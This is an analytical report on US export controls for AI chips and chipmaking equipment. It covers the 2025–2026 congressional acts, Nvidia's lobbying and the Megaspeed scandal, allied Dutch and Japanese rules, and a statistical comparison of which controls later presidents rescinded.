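The Senate included the act in the defense bill it passed in October 2025, but the House version had no equivalent, so negotiators had to decide whether to keep it. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the act, and the White House backed the campaign, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The final text, released on December 7, did not contain the act. Trump announced the H200 sales the next day.

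No vote broke the agreement between the parties. Senators who had supported the act could vote for the final defense bill even though it left the act out, because rejecting the bill would also have meant opposing military pay and weapons programs. Members who preferred to defer to Trump never had to vote against a popular China measure.

Weeks after Nvidia's opponents failed to get their proposal into statute, BIS adopted a condition similar to part of it. Its H200 rule of January 2026 required exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders. Because the condition is in a regulation, BIS can remove it at any time.

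### What the three acts would do

| Act | Sponsors | Main requirement | What a president would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch | Mast in the House, Banks in the Senate | Congressional review of chip sales, and a temporary ban on the best chips | The power to approve those sales quickly and privately |
| Chip Security | Huizenga and Foster in the House, Cotton in the Senate | Location checks on exported chips | The choice of whether to require tracking |
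| MATCH | Michael Baumgartner in the House, Ricketts and Kim in the Senate | Tighter allied controls on chipmaking machines | Some freedom to exempt allies |

Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, days after Trump approved exports of the H200. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reports that the draft covered any chip at least as capable as the H20. The administration would have to notify Congress before approving a sale to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or the Maduro government in Venezuela, and Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale through a joint resolution of disapproval.

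FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement by an advocacy group, compares this to the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. But Congress has never stopped an arms sale with a joint resolution. In 2019 it passed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Trump vetoed them. A joint resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Without the votes for an override, Congress would need the president to help block a sale that his own administration planned to approve.

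Krishnamoorthi introduced a bill in August 2025 that would have required Congress to pass a joint resolution approving each shipment of advanced chips to China, according to congress.wiki, a site that summarizes legislation. Mast's process, by contrast, lets a sale go ahead if Congress does nothing.

Congressional review could still matter because it delays sales and makes them harder to hide. BIS normally keeps licenses confidential, but under Mast's process members would hear about a sale before it happened. FDD Action cited an estimate that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028. Far fewer have arrived, largely because Beijing has held them back, but under current rules Congress might learn of a very large approval only afterward.

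The version in the 2026 defense bill would go beyond review by banning sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Blackwell chips are newer than the H200, and BIS already presumes that it will refuse licenses for one of them, the B200, so the ban would stop few current sales. Its main effect would be to prevent BIS from approving Blackwell chips later, for example as part of a trade deal.

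If Trump signed the bill in late December 2026, an 18-month ban would run until about June 2028, seven months before the next president takes office. Unless someone extended it, the ban, though written by Congress, would end sooner than the Huawei listing, which any president could have removed at any time.

The act would also make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips, as former Biden official Chris McGuire explained to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. BIS had started requiring these licenses on its own in November. Under the act, it could still decide how easily to grant them but couldn't simply drop the requirement.

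The Chip Security Act deals with chips that are exported legally from the United States and then diverted. According to *Chip Security Act*, PolicyRisk's summary of Cotton's bill, exporters would have 180 days to add a way to verify the location of covered chips, and would have to tell the Commerce Department if a chip had been moved or tampered with.

One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. A trusted server in Singapore sends a coded message that only that chip can answer. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers away, so even at the speed of light a message would take about 25 milliseconds to get there and back. If the chip answers in 10 milliseconds, it can't be in Shanghai. A slow answer is less informative, because network congestion can also cause one. This method also can't detect a Chinese company renting the chip over the internet while the chip stays in Singapore.

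The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the chip security bill in March 2026. Roll Call reported a vote of 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. A week before the vote, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

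The MATCH Act, as Baumgartner introduced it in April 2026, would have given the Netherlands, Japan and other allied suppliers of chipmaking machines 150 days to match American restrictions. If they didn't, the bill would have required BIS to extend US controls to their machines that use American technology. BIS can already do this under the foreign direct product rule, but it has chosen to exempt countries with equivalent controls.

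The original MATCH Act would also have banned selling China deep ultraviolet lithography machines, the generation before ASML's most advanced ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. It named five Chinese chip companies in the statute itself, which would have made them much harder to remove than companies on the Entity List. The Dutch government objected on ASML's behalf. McGuire said negotiators had softened the version in the defense bill, but that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several important machines that China can currently buy.

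### What changed in a year

The three acts made it into the December text partly because Nvidia had become a much less effective opponent. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was an Nvidia customer, is suspected of diverting chips. A federal indictment alleges that it helped divert sensitive AI technology to China, according to The Business Times. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

US officials have also accused Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, of having links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged a previously undisclosed relationship with her. The relationship became a policy issue because he had been lobbying Trump for looser controls while Nvidia sold to Megaspeed. He denies sharing sensitive information.

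Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, but the board reinstated him before he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. He told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had followed export rules (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Warren accused him of lying to the public and investors to justify his sales to China. Huang said his statements had been truthful.

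Republicans were hostile too. Ricketts questioned Huang's credibility and wanted to subpoena Nvidia's board. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chair, said of advanced chips going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Republicans had let the White House kill the GAIN AI Act a year earlier, but they were now prepared to compel Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify. The committee authorized a subpoena for him if he did not agree to appear on December 17.

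Scott's support mattered more than his speech. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three acts, and Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. He gave it shortly before the hearing began, so Huang's testimony can't have persuaded him, though the previous month's revelations may have.

Trump himself had not turned against Nvidia. He called Huang twice while Huang was away, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have administration officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. In September a White House spokesman had answered Democratic criticism by calling the administration's export controls the "most rigorous" in modern history. None of this was an endorsement of the acts.

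The acts may still have been easier for the White House to accept than the GAIN AI Act. The administration had already restricted remote access, and a temporary ban on selling Blackwells would mostly require Trump to continue his current policy. He would lose the option of offering Blackwells to Xi Jinping, but he could still offer H200s.

Vetoing the defense bill would also be politically damaging. When Trump vetoed one in December 2020, over issues other than chips, Congress overrode him. A separate chip bill would be much easier for him to veto.

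The midterm elections probably did less to get the acts into the bill. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 but don't take control until January 2027, so the members voting in December were the same as before the election. Leaders had also moved to add the acts months earlier. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described the effort in July, and by September Senate Republicans had agreed to put the acts in a large amendment to the defense bill.

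The result gave Republicans a reason to settle the issue before losing control of the agenda. From January, Democrats will decide which chip bills reach the floor and which officials receive subpoenas. Warren is in line to lead the Banking Committee. She told the December hearing that Americans had "spoken loudly" for aggressive action on AI, but she was talking about AI regulation in general, and voters who want that don't necessarily want tighter export controls.

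If Democrats win control in the midterms, Trump can still veto legislation, so the elections will probably change oversight more than the controls themselves during the last two years of his term. Hearings can embarrass officials who approve sales, which may make BIS more cautious even without a new law.

Both chambers released texts of the defense bill on December 8, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that they had not resolved every difference. The GAIN AI Act's fate shows that a measure in one chamber's text may not become law.

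### Conviction, opposition to Trump or a passing scandal?

A bipartisan group introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act that December, and the MATCH Act followed in April 2026. All three were on their way into the defense bill before Huang resigned, so the Megaspeed scandal can't explain their origin. It probably persuaded the last few holdouts and discouraged anyone from defending Nvidia in public.

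Opposition to Trump also poorly explains why Republicans backed these bills. Mast and all six original cosponsors of AI Overwatch were from Trump's party, and they introduced it in response to his own decision. They had little to gain from annoying him. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, names ten original cosponsors of MATCH, five Republicans and five Democrats.

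Among Democrats, conviction is harder to distinguish from opposition to Trump, because both are reasons to defend the controls. In September 2026, Schumer, Warren and Kim held a news conference about chip controls during Xi's visit to Washington, an obvious chance to make Trump look weak. Schumer called him the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". The White House replied that Democrats had done nothing while Biden let technology flow overseas. That was an exaggeration, since Biden did impose controls, but it was partly fair, because his administration never restricted the H20 and Congress didn't force it to.

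Members probably have different motives. Cotton had been pressing for chip tracking since 2025, while a colleague who showed no interest until Huang's resignation may only have been avoiding an awkward vote. The acts need support from both kinds of members to pass, but only members like Cotton are likely to keep supporting them when a president asks for an exception.

Later votes would help tell the motives apart. If a Democratic president took office in 2029 and approved Blackwell sales, Democrats who objected would show that they cared about more than opposing Trump. A Republican's vote to block a specific sale that Trump has approved is better evidence of conviction than a vote for a 4,000-page defense bill. Votes on funding more BIS inspectors would also help, because members who only want to look tough on China have little reason to support an expensive measure that gets little attention.

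A law prompted by a scandal can outlast it, as the 1999 satellite law did by more than a decade. But that law had no expiry date, so its opponents had to win a vote to end it. If the Blackwell ban passes with an 18-month limit, its supporters will have to win another vote to extend it, probably in an election year and after the Megaspeed affair is no longer in the news.

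## Do chip controls create their own defenders or their own opponents?

Whether Congress renews a temporary chip ban will depend partly on policy feedback, meaning how the ban has changed the companies and governments it affects. The ban may have created defenders, such as American cloud companies that get chips their Chinese rivals can't buy, and opponents, such as chipmakers that lose sales.

Companies report their revenue and lobbying costs, but outsiders usually have to infer what a company wants a particular rule to do and whether its lobbying made a difference.

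### Chipmakers and toolmakers

The October 2022 controls covered both AI chips and chipmaking machines, but China's importance to the companies selling them moved in opposite directions. The companies' annual reports give these shares of revenue from China:

| Company | Products | About 2022 | About 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | 21 percent | 13 percent |
| Applied Materials | Chipmaking machines | 28 percent | 37 percent |
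| Lam Research | Chipmaking machines | 31 percent | 42 percent |
| ASML | Lithography machines | 14 percent | 36 percent |

The toolmakers sold more because Chinese factories wanted machines for older types of chips, which the rules mostly didn't restrict, and bought extra in case the rules tightened. China's share of their sales fell somewhat in 2025. They might have sold even more without the controls, but nobody can measure how much more.

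Nvidia's loss from the controls is easy to overstate. Paul Triolo, a consultant whose firm advises technology companies, wrote in The Wire China that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had put the company's China revenue at half its level before the controls. That can only be true of China's share of Nvidia's revenue, because its Chinese sales had almost tripled in dollars. Nvidia had a clearer loss in April 2025, when the restriction on its H20 chip led it to take a $4.5 billion charge.

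The US-China Business Council, a trade group, said its members had lost revenue, laid off workers and cut research because of the controls. Its members want looser rules. The toolmakers' sales suggest the damage was uneven.

Large remaining sales give toolmakers a reason to resist new restrictions. In October 2025 Applied Materials told investors that the affiliates rule would reduce its sales by about $600 million over the next fiscal year. The rule's suspension a month later gave it a chance to recover them.

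Nvidia reported spending about $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and several times as much in 2025, when it was fighting the H20 restriction and the GAIN AI Act. Even the 2025 amount is tiny next to the company's revenue, which was $115.8 billion in one quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The lobbying figures also leave out Huang's conversations with Trump, which probably mattered more. The increase in spending is good evidence that Nvidia cared more about export policy, but it is a poor measure of the company's influence.

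An export control costs a chipmaker less when the company can sell all its chips elsewhere. Nvidia seemed close to that position in November 2026, when it forecast about $130 billion of revenue for the next quarter without assuming any data center computing sales to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Nvidia would probably lobby harder against the controls if demand elsewhere weakened.

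Despite the forecast, Nvidia may not have given up on China. 快科技's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) reports that the company's August forecast also left out chip sales to China, and Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there during the quarter. But after Huang resigned, the board set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls, and Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) described the new management as clearly more cautious about China.

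The November 2026 rule on remote access could provoke more opposition than the H200 restrictions did. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). That is 10 to 14 percent of a year's revenue at Nvidia's latest quarterly rate. Kress expected orders for newer chips to protect Nvidia's overall revenue. If she is right, the company has less reason to fight the rule, at least until supply catches up with demand.

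### AI developers and cloud companies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is one of the technology industry's best-known supporters of the controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and needs enormous numbers of chips, so it gains if its rivals get fewer and American buyers get more. But Tarun Chhabra, who runs its national security policy, argued for controls before he worked there, so the company's position may reflect conviction as well as self-interest.

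Cloud companies support some controls and oppose others, depending on which customers the rule favors. They disliked the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited where they could build. An Oracle executive attacked it in January 2025. A month later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, questioned parts of it, though Smith endorsed the overall goals of the controls. But in November 2025 Microsoft publicly backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones, and Amazon reportedly did so in private.

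That split matters to Nvidia because the biggest cloud and internet companies are also its biggest customers. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, they accounted for $60.1 billion, or about 56 percent, of its data center revenue, while licensed sales to China accounted for about 2 percent. During a shortage, Nvidia would be lobbying for permission to sell Chinese buyers chips that these customers want.

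The November 2026 rule also gave American cloud companies a reason to defend it, because it exempts them from the country licenses that a Malaysian competitor needs. If a later president dropped those licenses, the American companies would lose an advantage that the rule created.

This makes them the best candidates for defenders created by a chip control alone. That is an inference from what they gain, though, and they may value the advantage less than the Chinese customers they could lose under the same rule.

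### Compliance staff, officials and researchers

Triolo counts more than 800 pages of chip controls from the Biden years, which he says only a handful of officials understand. Rules this complicated create work for lawyers and compliance staff. But those people won't necessarily defend strict controls, since a law firm can earn just as much from explaining how to use a new exemption.

A company that has already paid for customer checks gains less from repeal, because it can't get the money back. It may also prefer a strict but stable rule to one that changes every few months. But few companies would turn down a large Chinese order after repeal just because they had built a good screening system.

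Security officials have better reasons to defend the controls, but a president can fire those officials. In February 2025 the new Commerce team dismissed two of the officials who understood the rules best. Triolo says the dismissals stunned allies, including Japan. More officials left BIS and the National Security Council later that year.

Support for controls persisted inside the government. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule for BIS to issue. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Officials outside BIS took up the work once the Megaspeed affair had made it politically useful. This differs from feedback, in which experience with the older controls would have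 produced the new defenders.

Research institutes may be the more durable group because a president can't fire their staff. Several people who designed Biden's controls came from CSET. After leaving government, they went back to outside organizations, where they continued to criticize looser rules and help others write stricter ones. But CSET was publishing plans for chip controls before the October 2022 rule, so the controls did not create these experts, though they probably raised demand for them.

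### The Netherlands and Japan

With its October 2022 controls, the United States asked its toolmakers to give up sales that Dutch and Japanese competitors could take. Allen and Goldston report that one US official admitted the controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an agreement in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July. In September the Netherlands began requiring them for some of ASML's deep ultraviolet lithography machines and certain other tools. Neither government named China in its rule. Both controlled lists of products because, as Allen and Goldston explain, allies often have no equivalent of the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule.

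These allied rules make an American repeal more awkward. Suppose Washington dropped its controls on etching machines, which carve circuits into silicon, while Japan kept its own. Applied Materials and Lam Research could then sell to Chinese factories that the Japanese company Tokyo Electron still couldn't supply. Japan had accepted the restriction at America's request, so it would have good reason to drop it too. A later president who wanted the control back would have to persuade Japan again, and Japan would have seen that Washington might change its mind.

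If the United States alone repealed its controls, China would also gain less than it seems. A factory for advanced chips needs machines from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, and American etching tools can't replace an ASML lithography machine. Lifting the American controls is therefore a less valuable concession in trade talks unless the allies lift theirs too.

Lost sales and resentment push the allies toward opposing the controls. By early 2025 Washington wanted them to stop servicing machines at some of China's most advanced factories. Triolo reports that the Dutch and Japanese governments resisted, partly because having their own engineers there helps keep Chinese competitors from taking the machines apart and copying them. Beijing had threatened serious retaliation, and the United States had offered Japan no concrete help finding other sources of the minerals China might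 cut off.

So far that resentment seems to have blocked new restrictions more than it has endangered old ones. The Netherlands extended its lithography controls to more machines in 2024. Both governments gave up something to satisfy Washington, but neither has an obvious way to get it back just by repealing its own rules, because the United States could use the foreign direct product rule to block many of the same sales.

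Controls that restrict American companies more than their foreign competitors can lead those companies to support wider controls. If Applied Materials can't get a restriction lifted, its next best outcome is for Tokyo Electron to face the same one. The MATCH Act would extend restrictions to foreign competitors in this way, and its sponsors present it as fairness for American firms. A toolmaker that opposed the original rule could sincerely support the bill.

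### Huawei, DeepSeek and Beijing's limits

The controls have also created a large Chinese interest in replacing American chips. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). It intends to use them for inference, or running finished models. It has tried training models on Huawei chips but still relies mainly on Nvidia for training, according to 鞭牛士Bianews' *DeepSeek，将采购16万颗华为AI芯片* (2026).

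Shortages of parts such as high-end memory will limit Huawei's production of its 950DT chip to hundreds of thousands in 2026, according to *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of DeepSeek's planned order. Huawei may need more than a year to fill that order. The United States has restricted sales of such memory to China since December 2024, so the shortage is some evidence that this control still works, although AI companies elsewhere are competing for the same memory.

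Huawei plans to launch two more AI chips in 2027, one in the first quarter and one in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The first is a training chip that will arrive three quarters early, but Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that Huawei admitted it couldn't meet demand. Huawei cut its planned system of linked chips from 15,488 chips to 4,096, according to 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水*, which quotes experts blaming limited factory capacity and memory.

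Beijing has protected Huawei's market by holding back American chips. In 2025 it discouraged companies from buying the H20. In July 2026 officials told developers they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favor Chinese chips for inference. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that the limit raised prices. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times its price a year earlier.

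Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips, even if their government doesn't want them to depend on those chips. Beijing let some in over the summer, but Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported that most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which couldn't supply the power to run them. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's newer, restricted Blackwell chips, possibly in data centers outside China.

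ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with US rules. The orders are worth over $35 billion at list price, according to AsiaOne, almost fifteen times Nvidia's licensed H200 sales in its latest quarter. They are hard to reconcile with a forecast of no data center computing revenue from China, so Nvidia may count the cards elsewhere or expect to deliver them later. If the orders go through, Nvidia will have more to lose from a lower performance threshold than it could soon gain from selling H200s.

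### If China stops buying

Chinese self-sufficiency could either strengthen or weaken the controls. If Beijing won't let Chinese companies buy American chips, Nvidia earns less from repeal and has less reason to lobby for it. But the controls also keep fewer chips out of China, so a president gives up less by dropping them.

In the simplest case these two effects cancel out, because both sides' stakes shrink by the same proportion. Suppose Chinese companies would buy 500,000 H200s if both governments allowed it, but Beijing permits only 200,000. Nvidia's possible sales fall by 60 percent, and so does the computing power that an American ban would keep out of China.

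But the chips aren't all equally valuable. Beijing has allowed H200s mainly for training, where Chinese chips are weakest. If the first 200,000 chips provide 60 percent of the benefit to Chinese AI developers, Beijing's limit would reduce Nvidia's possible sales by 60 percent but the security value of the American ban by only 40 percent. That would strengthen the case for keeping the ban.

A president who relies on Beijing to refuse the chips lets Beijing decide when to accept them. Beijing could allow more imports if Huawei's production fell short or a military need became urgent. The number of chips China would import today therefore understates the protection the American control provides.

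There is little evidence that lower sales make Nvidia lobby less. It lobbied hard in 2025 while Beijing was discouraging purchases of the H20, and a campaign costing a few million dollars still makes sense when billions in sales are at stake. Nvidia also wants to keep Chinese developers writing software for its chips, because they may not come back once they switch to Huawei's. In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". A company that fears losing a market permanently may lobby hardest when its sales there are low.

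### Which side is stronger?

Opponents of AI chip controls had the advantage from the summer of 2025 until at least the summer of 2026. Nvidia helped win looser rules for the H20 and H200 and helped keep the GAIN AI Act out of law. The companies that benefit from restricted exports had more money in total, but restricting exports was only one of their interests. Nvidia wanted to change a few specific rules, and its chief executive could call the president.

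The defenders gained influence in late 2026, though the scandal around Huang probably helped them more than any effect of the controls. If the chip shortage ends and Nvidia needs new customers, I expect the opponents to regain some influence. The exemption for American companies might limit their recovery by giving cloud companies a direct stake in the newer rules.

For chipmaking machines, the defenders of the existing controls look stronger. Toolmakers have kept a large legal business in China, so they have more reason to fight new restrictions than to lobby against existing ones. The Dutch and Japanese rules make repeal more complicated, and copying a machine is much harder than replacing a chip design with a weaker one. The United States has kept its main equipment restrictions since 2022.

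The survival of the controls on chipmaking tools isn't proof of feedback, because toolmakers have never had an advocate as close to Trump as Huang, and China may have asked for other things first. The controls have also given Chinese factories a reason to buy from local toolmakers such as Naura. If those companies learn to make the machines the United States now restricts, the controls would lose much of their purpose, as US limits on ordinary computers did in the 1990s.

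## Which factors predict that a restriction will be rescinded?

Presidents have most often weakened controls that they could offer China as concessions, or that limited ordinary buyers in many countries. Issuing a control in the last weeks of a term made no visible difference to whether it lasted. Industry opposition made no visible difference either, since companies also fought most of the controls that lasted.

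These patterns come from only sixteen measures, whereas researchers have studied thousands of executive orders. Sixteen measures are enough to cast doubt on some simple explanations, but too few to prove a better one.

### Sixteen measures compared

Several entries in the table are open to dispute, so the coding rules matter:

- "Months" runs from the start of the control to the next change of president. A dash means that the original control has not reached one.
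- "In use" means that companies had to comply before the handover, or before the reversal if there was no handover.
- "Reach" is wide if the control limits ordinary buyers in countries that are not under a US arms embargo. It is "China" if the control mainly targets Chinese users, wherever they are.
- "Allies" records whether allied governments adopted similar controls or publicly objected. A dash means there is no clear record of either.
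- "Industry against" is yes if a trade group or a leading supplier publicly fought the control or asked for looser rules.
- "Traded" is yes if the president treated the control as something to give up in dealings with Beijing.
- "Overtaken" is yes if mass-market or foreign products had caught up with what the control covered.
- "Fate" is the main change by the end of the next president's time in office, or by December 2026. "Loosened" includes raising a technical limit as well as easing the license review policy.

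| Measure | Form | Months | In use | Reach | Allies | Industry against | Traded | Overtaken | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer limits, 1996 | Rule, then statute | 60 | Yes | Wide | – | Yes | No | Yes | Loosened (Clinton, Bush) |
| Encryption limits, 1996 | Rule | 50 | Yes | Wide | – | Yes | No | Yes | Loosened (Clinton) |
| Satellites, 1999 | Statute | 22 | Yes | Wide | – | Yes | No | Yes | Kept |
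| ZTE ban, 2018 | Order | – | Yes | China | – | No | Yes | No | Rescinded (Trump) |
| Huawei listing, 2019 | Listing | 20 | Yes | China | – | Yes | No | No | Tightened (Biden) |
| Huawei foreign product rule, 2020 | Rule | 8 | Yes | China | – | Yes | No | No | Kept |
| SMIC listing, 2020 | Listing | 1 | Yes | China | – | Yes | No | No | Kept |
| AI chip limits, 2022 | Rule | 27 | Yes | China | – | Yes | Unclear | No | Loosened (Trump) |
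| Chipmaking equipment limits, 2022 | Rule | 27 | Yes | China | For | Yes | No | No | Tightened (Trump) |
| Wider chip rule, 2023 | Rule | 14 | Yes | Mixed | – | Yes | No | No | Kept |
| Memory and equipment, 2024 | Rule | 1 | Yes | China | Partly for | No | No | No | Kept |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Rule | 0 | No | Wide | Against | Yes | No | No | Unenforced, then mostly rescinded (Trump) |
| Foundry rule, 2025 | Rule | 0 | No | China | – | No | No | No | Tightened (Trump) |
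| H20 restriction, 2025 | Letter | – | Yes | China | – | Yes | Yes | No | Loosened (Trump) |
| Chip-design software, 2025 | Letters | – | Yes | China | – | No | Yes | No | Rescinded (Trump) |
| Affiliates rule, 2025 | Rule | – | Yes | China | – | No | Yes | No | Suspended (Trump) |

The 2022 rule has two rows because Trump loosened its limits on AI chips and tightened its limits on equipment. The chip limits are marked "unclear" on trading because the H200 decision followed both a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia. The 2023 rule's reach is marked as mixed because it also covered some countries not under arms embargoes.

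Companies still pay large fines under some of the measures marked "kept". In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million because two of its subsidiaries had supplied Huawei with sensors and software made in Germany, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The case rested on the 2020 foreign direct product rule, which was by then in force under a third administration.

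### Testing each factor

Presidents weakened eight of the sixteen measures, which means they loosened, suspended, stopped enforcing or rescinded them. If a factor predicts weakening, the share of measures weakened among those with that factor should be well above or below half.

| Factor | Weakened when present | Weakened when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Letter or order to particular companies | 3 of 3 | 5 of 13 |
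| One month or less before a handover (successor's changes only) | 1 of 4 | 2 of 8 |
| Compliance already begun | 7 of 14 | 1 of 2 |
| Wide reach | 3 of 4 | 5 of 12 |
| Some allied backing | 0 of 2 | 8 of 14 |
| Industry opposition | 5 of 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Traded with China | 4 of 4 | 4 of 12 |
| Overtaken by technology | 2 of 3 | 6 of 13 |

Bargaining has the best score, but its test is the least fair because the factor is partly defined by the outcome. The clearest sign that a president was willing to trade a control is that he traded it. A forecaster needs something visible on the day BIS acts, such as whether the two governments were already in a trade dispute. By that standard, the Huawei listing of May 2019 would also count, because BIS issued it during a tariff war, but that restriction stayed in place. Four of the five restrictions that meet the standard were therefore removed, and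 bargaining still looks like the strongest factor.

Letters and orders have the same problem, since all three cases also involved bargaining. And BIS's August 2022 letter to Nvidia led within weeks to a published rule that is still in the regulations. Letters suit an administration in a hurry, and it hasn't fully decided to keep some of the restrictions it issues in a hurry.

In July 2025, the administration lifted its broad restriction on chip-design software. That same month, BIS penalized Cadence, which sells it. Miller & Chevalier report that Cadence admitted 61 violations over sales to a Chinese military university on the Entity List and faced combined civil and criminal penalties of $140 million. The listing still restricted what the university could buy after the broader restriction was lifted.

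Wide reach is a more useful predictor because an observer can see it in advance. The exception is the satellite law, which the president had no way to loosen. BIS's firearms rules offer a rough check from outside the chip industry. A Biden-era rule set a presumption of denial for civilian firearms going to 36 countries and required licenses to send sporting shotguns to allies. BIS removed both provisions in September 2025. The politics of gun exports differ from those of chip exports, so this is only mild support.

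The evidence on allied backing fits the expected pattern, but it is weak because it comes from only two cases. Both involve chipmaking equipment, which is also hard to copy and comes from few suppliers, so those traits could explain the outcome instead.

Industry opposition is a weak predictor of rescission because eleven of the sixteen measures had organized opponents. The outcome seems to depend on whether companies can reach the president and whether he already wants the same thing. Nvidia had both advantages in 2025, while the Semiconductor Industry Association had neither in 2021.

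Technological change explains the computer and encryption cases much better than the recent ones. The wide availability of comparable products has not yet made any chip control introduced since 2018 pointless. That may change, since the 2022 performance threshold will be more than six years old at the next handover.

### Do presidents undo their own controls more often?

Of the thirteen measures that date from 2018 or later, the presidents who imposed them weakened four (31 percent). Nine of the thirteen reached a handover, and the next president weakened two of those (22 percent). One more reversal by a successor would have closed the gap. If only outright rescission counts, the imposing presidents rescinded 2 of 13 (15 percent) and their successors 1 of 9 (11 percent). The supposed pattern is therefore much weaker than the headlines of 2025 suggest.

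Trump made all six decisions to weaken a measure. He weakened four of the seven measures he had imposed, while Biden weakened none of his six. Of the measures reaching their first handover, Trump weakened two of the six he inherited, and Biden weakened none of the three he inherited.

This could be luck. If the four self-reversals were distributed at random among the thirteen measures, all four would be among Trump's seven in 35 of 715 possible combinations, or about 5 percent of the time. But the three reversals of 2025 came from overlapping talks with the same government, so counting them separately overstates the evidence. Counting them as one leaves Trump with two reversals out of five measures and raises the chance to 18 percent.

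The choice of measures also makes Trump look more changeable than he was. Miller & Chevalier count 143 additions to the Entity List in four batches between March and October 2025, and only one removal through June 2026. The Takshashila Institution notes that the March additions included six subsidiaries of the Chinese server maker Inspur, which Biden's officials had listed in 2023. Most of these listings drew little attention because nothing happened to them afterward. If each batch counted as a measure, Trump would have reversed four of his own eleven measures rather than four of seven, though some of the listed companies have nothing to do with chips.

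Some of the difference between the presidents may come from when they discarded weak ideas. Biden's officials considered restricting chips like the H20 but never did, so there was no restriction to reverse. Trump's officials restricted chip-design software and then rescinded the restriction.

Clinton also loosened his own computer and encryption limits, so self-reversal is not unique to Trump. But Clinton did so mostly because of technology and pressure at home, and he got no concession from a rival government in return. The best explanation for the recent cases is that Trump was willing to bargain over controls and the Chinese government had minerals to bargain with. Another president facing the same shortage of rare earths might have made some of the same trades.

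### An estimate for inherited controls

A simple way to turn a short record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. If presidents removed k of n inherited measures, the estimated chance that they will remove the next one is

**(k + 1) / (n + 2)**

The formula adds one imaginary removal and one imaginary survival to the record. Without them, nine survivals and no removals would give an estimated removal probability of zero.

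Here n is 9, the number of chip measures since 2018 that have reached a handover. Each counts once, at its first handover. The answer depends on what counts as removal:

| What counts as removal | Record | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted text only, as of October 2026 | 0 of 9 | 1/11 = 9 percent |
| Deleted or unenforced text | 1 of 9 | 2/11 = 18 percent |
| The same, plus looser limits or review | 2 of 9 | 3/11 = 27 percent |

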